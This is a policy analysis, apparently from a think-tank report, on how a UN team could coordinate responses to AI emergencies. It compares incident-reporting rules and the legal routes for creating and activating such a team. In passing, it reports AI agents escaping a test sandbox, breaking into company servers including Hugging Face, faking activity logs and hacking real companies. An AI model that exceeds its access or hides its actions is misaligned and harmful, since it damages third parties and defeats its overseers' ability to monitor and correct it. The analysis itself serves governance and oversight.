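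More such promises followed in November. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the biggest AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to check the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings when serious incidents occur. This is probably the Paris Call for AI Security, which President Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed (allAfrica, 2026). The companies' involvement is an advance because they usually hold the first evidence. Macron also wants to make market access conditional on accepting the principles, which would give the signatories some leverage over foreign developers. Three days after the Paris pledge, Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI security (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those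 who promise to share warnings still need to know whom to contact.

#### The institutes and Altman's forum

The skill is easier to find in the institutes that test AI models for governments. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members came from nine countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

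Chesterman and Hall note that the network is already developing shared approaches to measurement and evaluation. This work is planned and can take weeks, so it doesn't prepare people to respond to an emergency at any hour. But an evaluator who has spent months studying how agents behave is probably the best person to read a runaway agent's files. The rapid response network proposed in Just Security would have the institutes do this work. It would need a duty rota, a secure way to exchange files and each government's permission, all of which seem achievable within a year.

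OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a different group on 2 July, in a Financial Times article calling for a "simple framework". Chesterman and Hall describe his proposal as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They consider it better than leaving every country to improvise, but note that Altman's article didn't mention the UN.

The forum's great advantage would be that its leader, the United States, could compel the companies behind most frontier models, but the other members would depend on Washington's judgement. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic's latest models offline to comply with export controls, five days before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for American leadership on AI. Macron was glad that American officials saw the danger but called the move "strictly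 nationalist". The episode suggests that the United States can act fast on a model and that its allies may have little say.

A forum also learns only what its members know and choose to share. On the day Altman's article appeared, OpenAI had not yet discovered that its agents had broken into its own server, so the other members would probably not have heard about it.

### Common rules first

UN Secretary-General António Guterres would begin with rules. On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Guterres called on member states to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he asked them to develop it within a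 year.

According to allAfrica, the framework would include:

- safeguards and standards that all countries hold in common
- similar methods of testing
- minimum rules on transparency
- outside evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models
- help for countries that could not apply all this alone

The list does not include emergency response, though Guterres did ask for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he wanted common terms and comparable evaluations. These measures would better prepare responders, but most of the learning would happen after an incident was over.

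The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, according to Xinhua, urges governments, businesses, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants separately asked for stronger institutions to "manage and respond to" AI risks, particularly in poorer regions, and for shared regional pools of computer chips. Xinhua mentions no request for a UN duty desk or alert system. The requested measures would help a country like C in the invented emergency, but only after years of training and investment.

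The summit's most concrete idea for handling an emergency came from Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. In a public conversation with Guterres, she agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". Such a switch would be useful if the failing system were one the country had bought, such as software for its electricity grid, but it wouldn't stop an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from rented servers abroad.

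There is a good argument for settling the rules before hiring a team. Governments that define an incident differently will disagree about whether to report it, and a company with no duty to share its records may ignore a request for them. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general treaty on shared objectives and decision-making, followed by protocols on the most urgent problems, including one on global public safety and security. States could set up a coordination team under that protocol, with clearer authority than the General Assembly alone could give it. President Erdoğan of Türkiye has also called for a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). His foreign minister had signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, so a government can evidently support both.

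But some of the failures of 2026 were not failures of rules. Australia, for example, could have had a named contact point without a treaty. Negotiators who have never watched an emergency may also write the wrong rules. The escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested did badly on near misses, for instance. A year of real alerts would probably improve them more than another year of drafting.

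### An agency with an emergency department

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall want the next step to be a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. They argue that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate, that national rules are diverging, that companies resist outside scrutiny, and that most countries are missing out on both the benefits and the decision-making.

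The proposed agency would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for safety testing, incident reporting and monitoring. It would also help governments build regulatory capacity and provide a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

Chesterman and Hall warn that the first AI crisis could be a cyberattack, a financial shock or a biological incident, but their list of functions for an agency doesn't include responding to one. An emergency department would be a natural addition, like the nuclear agency's emergency centre. In quiet months its staff could test models and advise regulators, work that a separate duty desk would not have. This would keep their skills fresh and make the department's cost easier to justify. In an emergency, they might also have already tested the model that was failing.

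The agency's other duties could interfere with its emergency work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI. If the agency did the auditing, a company that called the emergency department would be reporting an accident to its own inspector. However, some large developers seem open to oversight in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic both want an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*, and Xinhua reported that Amodei told the Security Council that states need ways to assess frontier capabilities.

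Chesterman and Hall would have committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies begin without waiting for a universal treaty. The United States and China could join later. They suggest Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible founders. Of these, only Germany, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were among the first signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call, so the two coalitions overlap only partly.

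China has already founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, mostly low- and middle-income ones (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). It concentrates on technology transfer and development, and Mills mentions no emergency role. It could acquire one, since China has a national plan for AI emergencies and could train other members to use something similar. However, Western governments would probably not report a breach to an organisation led by Beijing, and Beijing would probably not report one to Altman's forum.

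The Chinese organisation and the Finnish–Norwegian group include at most about 59 states between them, so more than 130 UN members belong to neither.

### How soon, and what a UN team could borrow

The table sets out what each proposal might contribute in an emergency. The times are rough estimates, apart from Guterres's target.

| Proposal | On the day of an emergency | Time to build | What it could give a UN team |
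|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian coalition | Ministers confer; members order data centres at home to cut off machines | Months for contact points, years for a new institution | Political backing and early money |
| Network of AI institutes | Analysts examine the system and compare findings | 6 to 12 months for a duty rota | Analysts on loan, second opinions |
| Altman's forum | The developer and the US government join one call | Months, if Washington wants it | Company contacts, forwarded warnings |
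| Guterres's framework | Responders use common terms; no staff of its own | One year (his target), probably longer | Definitions, reporting rules, perhaps a mandate |
| Chesterman–Hall agency | An emergency department responds, if the founders create one | 2 to 4 years | Permanent staff, premises, test results |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No known role | Already exists; a new role would need members' agreement | Contacts in countries with few experts, perhaps in China too |

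Guterres's target looks ambitious. The UN's advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in September 2024. The Panel's first report and the Dialogue's first session took another 22 months, even though neither placed new obligations on anyone. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to see the framework through.

The time needed to set up treaties and international organisations varies widely. The 1985 ozone convention had a protocol with binding limits in force within four years, while the 1992 climate convention took thirteen. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. China's organisation took about a year from proposal to launch. A determined sponsor or a small group of founders can evidently move faster than the whole UN, as Chesterman and Hall assume.

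None of these proposals rules out a coordination team. The Finnish–Norwegian call asks UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms, and Chesterman and Hall insist that the UN must be part of the answer. Altman's forum would leave the UN out but could still forward warnings to it. The proposals are more likely to compete with the team for people and money. Few experts can analyse a frontier model, and a government that lends two of them to the institutes' network may have none left for the UN. Ministers who have already signed several declarations may also believe that the problem is being dealt with.

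The best reason to start with a small group is that a UN team with no trusted contacts would have little to pass on. The main danger is that the founders would decide who else joins, and when. Pakistan told the General Assembly that slowing frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", and a closed group for emergency warnings invites the same complaint. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

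As a compromise, the institutes could set up their duty rota first, and a small UN desk could give every other country a number to call. The desk would verify the caller, pass the case to an institute and send back whatever advice the institute was free to share. The desk could start work while diplomats were still negotiating the framework, but only if the institutes' governments agreed to take calls from countries outside their network.

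## Would companies and governments report in time?

A UN desk can pass on only what somebody tells it. Before a warning crosses a border, someone has to notice the event, realise that it matters and tell an outsider, who then has to pass it on. Reporting rules mostly get people to tell outsiders sooner. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that in the Medicare case, OpenAI waited a month between discovering the intrusion and telling the Australian government. That accounts for about 30 of the 84 days before Australia heard. OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusion during the other days, so even a rule requiring instant reporting would have left a delay of more than seven weeks.

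### The nuclear treaty

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for almost three days. It made its first announcement on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments agreed on an early warning treaty that September. According to the IAEA, it took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states had accepted it.

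The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) puts the duty to report on states, even if a private company had the accident. A state must report if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where, then "promptly" provide further details, including the "assumed or established cause". The IAEA must forward the first notice at once to its members and any other country at risk. The states and the IAEA must each keep a contact point available at all times.

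Much of this treaty would suit AI emergencies. A state may not delay its report until it is sure of the cause, and it can mark details as confidential. But the treaty leaves the state to judge whether its own accident qualifies. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and a state can opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins.

Japan first notified the IAEA of the Fukushima accident on the day of the earthquake in March 2011, but details came more slowly. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, publicly asked for better information and flew to Tokyo within a week. Japan took a month to raise the accident to the top of the international severity scale, level with Chernobyl, and neighbouring countries complained of too little warning before Japan released contaminated water into the sea. The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents seems to have worked for the first alert,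 but much less well for the follow-up information that responders need.

Other states have stayed silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had taken place there, and no country has ever reported an accident that would explain the cloud.

If a state doesn't report a nuclear accident, its neighbours can usually detect the fallout and use wind patterns to trace where it came from. AI agents leave traces too, but Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs whose agents had broken in. An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would therefore depend more on honest reporting than the nuclear treaty does.

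### The health rules

The International Health Regulations (2005) bind almost every country and set exact deadlines. Governments rewrote them after the SARS outbreak, when China told the World Health Organization (WHO) little for roughly three months. A country must assess reports of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event might amount to an international emergency, the country then has 24 hours to notify the WHO. The WHO decides separately whether to declare an emergency.

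A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. For most other events, officials use a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the regulations, which asks four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Answering yes to two of the questions is enough to require a report. On 31 December 2019, for example, the health authority in Wuhan knew of 27 people with pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severely ill. Seven severe cases out of 27 is serious and an unknown cause is unusual, so a report was due even though nobody yet knew whether the disease would spread abroad.

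The WHO actually learned of the cluster that day from a notice on the Wuhan authority's website and from an outbreak mailing list. On 1 January it asked China to confirm the cluster. The regulations allow 24 hours for an initial reply, and China sent details on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but nobody published the genome until 11 January. So a government with reasons to hesitate didn't report promptly, even under a precise rule with a short deadline.

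The WHO could act anyway, because the regulations let it use unofficial reports and then ask the government concerned to verify them. If that government won't cooperate and the risk is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. It has estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. The use of unofficial reports is probably the most useful precedent for a coordination team, since a team that accepted reports only from governments would have missed several of the 2026 breaches, which victims and independent researchers exposed.

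### The rules for AI

No treaty appears to require anyone to report an AI incident, so the duties come from national, state and EU law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can act.

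The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the reporting deadline. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) counts four categories of incident and finds that three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

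New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027. An earlier version of the New York bill required a report even when there was only the potential for serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The final law uses California's definition, so it covers the same small set of events.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

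A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". It allows two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

A separate article of the Act covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the article's purpose as giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns. But a company has to report only once harm has occurred, so the first victims get no warning. China has faster rules for cybersecurity. Since November 2025, its critical infrastructure operators have had to report major incidents within an hour, though only to Chinese authorities.

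The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 criteria for what a report should contain, such as the harm, who suffered it and the AI system involved. Seven are mandatory, but the framework creates no duty to report and sets no deadline. The European Commission says it is seeking alignment with the framework, which would help a coordination team compare reports from different countries. A duty officer taking the first call needs far fewer than 29 answers, so the framework is better suited to the fuller report that comes later.

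| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | An actual or likely radioactive release that may affect another country | "Forthwith" | Countries at risk and the IAEA |
| International Health Regulations | Two yeses out of four, or a listed disease | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |
| California SB 53 | Serious harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State emergency services office; for the 24-hour report, an authority able to act |
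| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office |
| OECD framework | None | None | Whoever adopts it |

### Would these rules have caught the Hugging Face breach?

Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

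Sources disagree about whether the law's exclusion covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and, as far as they know, had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the deception easier to argue, but a lawyer would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that, under a law like this, deciding whether an incident must be reported requires information that the report itself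 is supposed to provide.

European lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required this breach to be reported. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably didn't, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex notes that nobody is sure how it applies once a model escapes into real systems. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

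OpenAI still told the Commission about its incident before the public heard, and so did Anthropic, a Commission official said on 31 July, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. So at least one authority outside the United States got early notice, but only after the break-in was over, and none of the rules obliged the Commission to warn other countries.

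The next table shows when reports would have been due, counting from two possible dates of discovery. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had broken into one of the company's own servers. On 20 July, they linked their agents to the breach of Hugging Face. The rows for the two treaties show the deadlines that similar rules for AI would have set if OpenAI had told the US government on the day of discovery.

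| Rule | Was a report due? | Deadline counted from 5 July | Deadline counted from 20 July | Would a foreign government have received it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style treaty | Doubtful, since both companies are based in the United States | 5 July | 20 July | Yes, if the US government judged that other countries were at risk |
| Health-style treaty | Probably, as an unusual event that could spread | 8 July | 23 July | Yes, through the international body |
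| California SB 53 | No, according to state officials | 20 July | 4 August | No |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, had they been in force | Probably not | 8 July | 23 July | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | 10 July | 25 July | The EU itself; others only by agreement |

Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. If the rules with fixed deadlines had applied to what OpenAI found on 5 July, all but California's would have required a report before the break-in began. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, none would have, and California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

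Under a health-style rule, the victim's report could also have triggered an international alert. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by 16 July. With 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification, the US government would have had to alert other countries by 19 July, a day before anyone knew whose agents were behind the breach. Only the health-style rule would have required an alert this early, because it applies even when the cause is unknown.

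### Reporting the near misses

GovAI's brief of September 2026 recommends changes that would start the reporting clock closer to 5 July. Mandatory reporting would apply to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or use inside the company. The changes would also specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its owner. Better tracing might have connected Hugging Face's investigation with OpenAI's sooner.

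GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The reviews that OpenAI allowed show why. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. A coordination team would have learned little from their report about why the early warnings failed.

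Requiring companies to report near misses would not be enough on its own, because their staff would still have to recognise one. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert would presumably have decided that it wasn't worth reporting. A law could avoid relying on staff judgement by listing clear-cut events that companies must always report, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to file its first report in May. The law would also produce many trivial reports, which a small team would need a way to sort.

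### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that reports an incident can expect questions. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. OpenAI did not file a report with the Office when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, or when they used a German-language website as a message board.

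Independent researchers exposed the RubyGems case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report narrowly. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI may have had a fair legal case for not reporting, but other companies will notice that disclosure brought it more scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena warn that this will happen as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary.

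Fear of prosecution is probably a weaker motive in the United States. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself. A company may worry more about its customers, its share price and its secrets. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

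Governments have similar reasons not to report promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that reports a dangerous AI system might expect other countries to block its companies' products. Many governments also lack procedures for passing on reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

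### What might make reporting safer

The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps a little, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report against them. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.

Under a long-running American program, pilots who report their own mistakes within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. Similar terms for AI would cover what OpenAI found on 5 July but not the breach of Hugging Face, which had a victim. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, since current laws mostly overlook near misses and companies can hide them more easily than other events.

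Splitting the report in two would also help. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough account after the event, in cases where rapid reporting would interfere with the response. This would address the concern, raised in slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, that deadlines can be too short for thorough analysis. It would also have suited the Medicare case, in which OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

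Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have already agreed to share information confidentially with each other about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. The agreement does little for a victim outside the group. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body behind it, argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response need separate mechanisms. The NIST slides add that sharing information should not accidentally trigger a reporting duty. A coordination team should therefore tell callers from the start whether it will pass anything to a regulator. Otherwise a company's lawyers will probably advise silence, as they did in the invented emergency.

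Employees could also report incidents. According to the California Legislature, California protects staff at large developers who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. That protection may not cover someone who told a UN team about a near miss. Victims have fewer legal worries than employees, and the draft mandate would let the coordination team accept reports from users and victims as well as companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that do the same.

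Governments also have to share reports with each other. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. A coordination team could ask to join such agreements, but it would need to show that it can keep the information confidential.

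### What would settle the question

The record so far is short, and OpenAI accounts for most of the known cases, partly because it has disclosed more than most of its rivals. In September, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. KQED noted in July that silence from other developers doesn't mean that nothing has happened. Counting reports alone could therefore make a company look more dangerous because it discloses more.

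A better measure would start with incidents that outsiders discover. For each one, investigators could check whether the developer already knew and, if so, whether it had told any government. The RubyGems case and the German-language website both count against relying on companies to report to the AI Office. The UNCTAD case is unclear because the date of OpenAI's notice isn't public. These three cases all involve one developer, and twenty from several developers would be much stronger evidence.

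New evidence should arrive in 2027. For every report, New York and Illinois could publish the date the company discovered the incident and the date it reported it to the state, without naming the company. If outsiders expose several breaches and the states receive no reports, the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow or companies are ignoring it. A clear ruling from the AI Office on the Hugging Face breach would show whether the five-day deadline applies to models that escape during testing.

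To learn how many useful warnings a coordination team could have passed on, a few governments and the European Commission could list in confidence every notice of an AI incident they received in 2026, when it arrived and which other countries it concerned. If there were only one or two such warnings, the main case for the team would be the help it gives after an attack, and governments might do better to spend the money on detecting incidents.

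## Who could activate the team, and with what authority?

Somebody also needs the authority to act on a report, which requires separate decisions to create the coordination team and to activate it. Governments or the UN's leaders would create the team once, and could spend years doing so. The coordinator might have to activate it several times a year, and has one hour to do so under the working design described earlier. A legal route that is too slow for activation can therefore still be a good way to create the team.

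### The legal routes

The quickest route is through the Secretary-General. As the organisation's chief administrative officer under the UN Charter, he can reassign staff, appoint advisers and convene groups without a vote. In April 2022, António Guterres convened a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance. The General Assembly welcomed it a month later, according to the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). A small AI desk inside the UN's digital office could start in the same way, but it would have to borrow staff or rely on donations, and a later Secretary-General could close it.

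Article 99 of the Charter also lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council anything he thinks may threaten international peace. Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution. In an AI emergency, invoking Article 99 would get the Council's attention quickly, but it wouldn't give the Secretary-General any additional powers.

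The General Assembly, which controls the UN's budget, can create a UN body by majority vote, and no state has a veto there.

Only the Security Council can give orders to an unwilling state. If the Council decided that a runaway AI system threatened international peace, it could within hours require every government to disconnect the machines running the system. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council's power is weakest over the two governments that could do the most to stop an emergency. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center notes that UN members also disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Four Council members took no position on that question in their joint statement on AI of 31 December 2025.

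A treaty could oblige governments to report incidents, answer the team's questions and let its experts in, but it would bind only those that joined. Some treaties take decades, but governments frightened by Chernobyl agreed on the nuclear notification treaty within five months of the accident.

The remaining route is to use an agency that already exists. The WHO could probably respond under its present rules if someone used AI to make a biological weapon, but its mandate doesn't cover runaway AI agents on rented servers. The International Telecommunication Union is closer to the subject, but its members set its overall direction at a conference held every four years, so a new emergency role might have to wait for the next one.

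The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Speed | Exposure to a veto | Funding | Power over unwilling states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's administrative powers | Days or weeks | None | Borrowed staff, donations, small emergency funds | None |
| Article 99 | A Council meeting within days | Full, if the Council is to decide anything | None | None |
| General Assembly resolution | Days if states agree, otherwise months or years | None | UN budget, which needs a two-thirds vote | None |
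| Security Council decision | Hours or days | Full | Usually the UN budget, through the Assembly | Can bind every state |
| Treaty | Months to decades | None, but any state can stay out | Members' contributions | Binds only the states that join |
| Existing agency | Days if its mandate already fits, otherwise a year or more | None | The agency's budget and donors | Usually none |

These routes can be combined. The Secretary-General could open a desk, the Assembly could give it a mandate a year or two later, and a treaty could eventually add reporting duties. The team would still need a separate rule for activation. Consulting governments before each activation would take up most of the team's first day, so the Secretary-General would probably have to delegate the decision to the coordinator and be told afterwards.

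### The Emergency Platform

Guterres has already asked member states for standing authority to activate an emergency response, and they didn't give it to him. In September 2021 he proposed an Emergency Platform to bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts during a global crisis of any kind. It would have had contact points, extra staff on call and regular exercises, but no permanent organisation. A large enough crisis would have triggered it automatically.

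According to the United Nations, governments welcomed the idea in early consultations but wanted to know what would trigger the platform, who would belong to it and who would pay. They also worried that it would duplicate existing arrangements.

In a March 2023 policy brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly for "a standing authority" to convene an emergency platform. He would first consult the Assembly's president, the governments and agencies concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. He would also weigh how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether an existing body could handle it. UN agencies would lend experts from a roster drawn up in advance, and existing budgets would cover the first costs. The brief listed seven kinds of possible shock, including large-scale disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen events,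 but not AI.

The objections grew more specific as the negotiations went on. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, described a complaint that only a crisis that hurt rich countries would count as big enough. Hoffman expected China and the G77 group of developing countries to argue that "complex global shock", the brief's term for such a crisis, was code for the interests of great powers. There were also disputes over what data should trigger the platform. Even so, Hoffman predicted in early September 2024 that states would agree on some mechanism.

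Leaders adopted the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) on 22 September, and its final text doesn't mention an Emergency Platform. In Action 54, they only asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states, with "national ownership and consent" as a guiding principle. The Pact also defines a complex global shock more narrowly than the 2023 brief did. The brief required severe disruption for a significant proportion of the world's people, and the Pact requires it for a significant proportion of countries as well. The hypothetical emergency in three countries would fall far short of that definition.

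Some governments objected even to this. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of matters within states' domestic jurisdiction, which concerned the whole Pact rather than the platform in particular. The official United Nations record lists Belarus and Nicaragua among its partners, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists Iran and Syria as co-sponsors too. Russia also complained that the negotiations had lacked transparency. The African Group moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, as Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024) reported, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. Open hostility to UN involvement was therefore rare, and it was the wider group of states negotiating the text that had removed the automatic trigger.

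Progress since then has been slow. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a web page that tracks this part of the Pact, records that an internal task team was in place by the end of April 2025. A short paper mapping existing mechanisms was due two months later and is also marked as complete. The Secretary-General's office planned to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025 but does not appear to have published any outcome.

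The Pact still leaves some room for a coordination team. Action 54 upholds the Secretary-General's role in convening states and coordinating the UN system, and no UN body has a mandate for AI emergencies, so a new team would not duplicate one. A team that only answered calls and passed on warnings would arguably fall within existing authorities, but one that activated itself in a crisis and told governments what to do would closely resemble the platform they turned down.

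### Protocols agreed beforehand

Chatham House argues more generally that governments should draft agreements in calm periods, because in a crisis they rarely invent new arrangements and more often bring existing ones into force. They can draft the text without committing money or settling the hardest questions about sovereignty, and leave approval until a crisis makes it politically possible.

Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment as an example of drafting an agreement in advance. Under the amendment, countries agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a draft years earlier, so governments could agree fairly quickly once the politics changed. Chatham House sets three conditions for doing this with AI. The draft must fix its scope and main obligations, including the technical terms. It must be modular, so that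 governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis. And it should rely on existing ways of enforcing agreements where it can.

An organisation can use its own procedures whenever a crisis affects its mandate, so institutional protocols, like those suggested for the UN's digital office, don't need governments' approval at that point, as a draft treaty would. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries and central banks, could extend its crisis procedures to financial shocks caused by AI. Crossing pre-agreed "red lines" could activate such protocols. For instance, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, a duty to report the threat would begin at once.

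This is a good solution to the problem of speed, but it works only if the crisis falls within the organisation's mandate. None of the digital office's five functions covers incidents, so someone would have to interpret one of them broadly or persuade the Assembly to add another. The Emergency Platform is also an awkward precedent, because states declined to approve that set of protocols in advance during a calm period, when Chatham House expects agreement to be easier. A narrower protocol that bound only the digital office's staff might have a better chance, since it would require less of governments.

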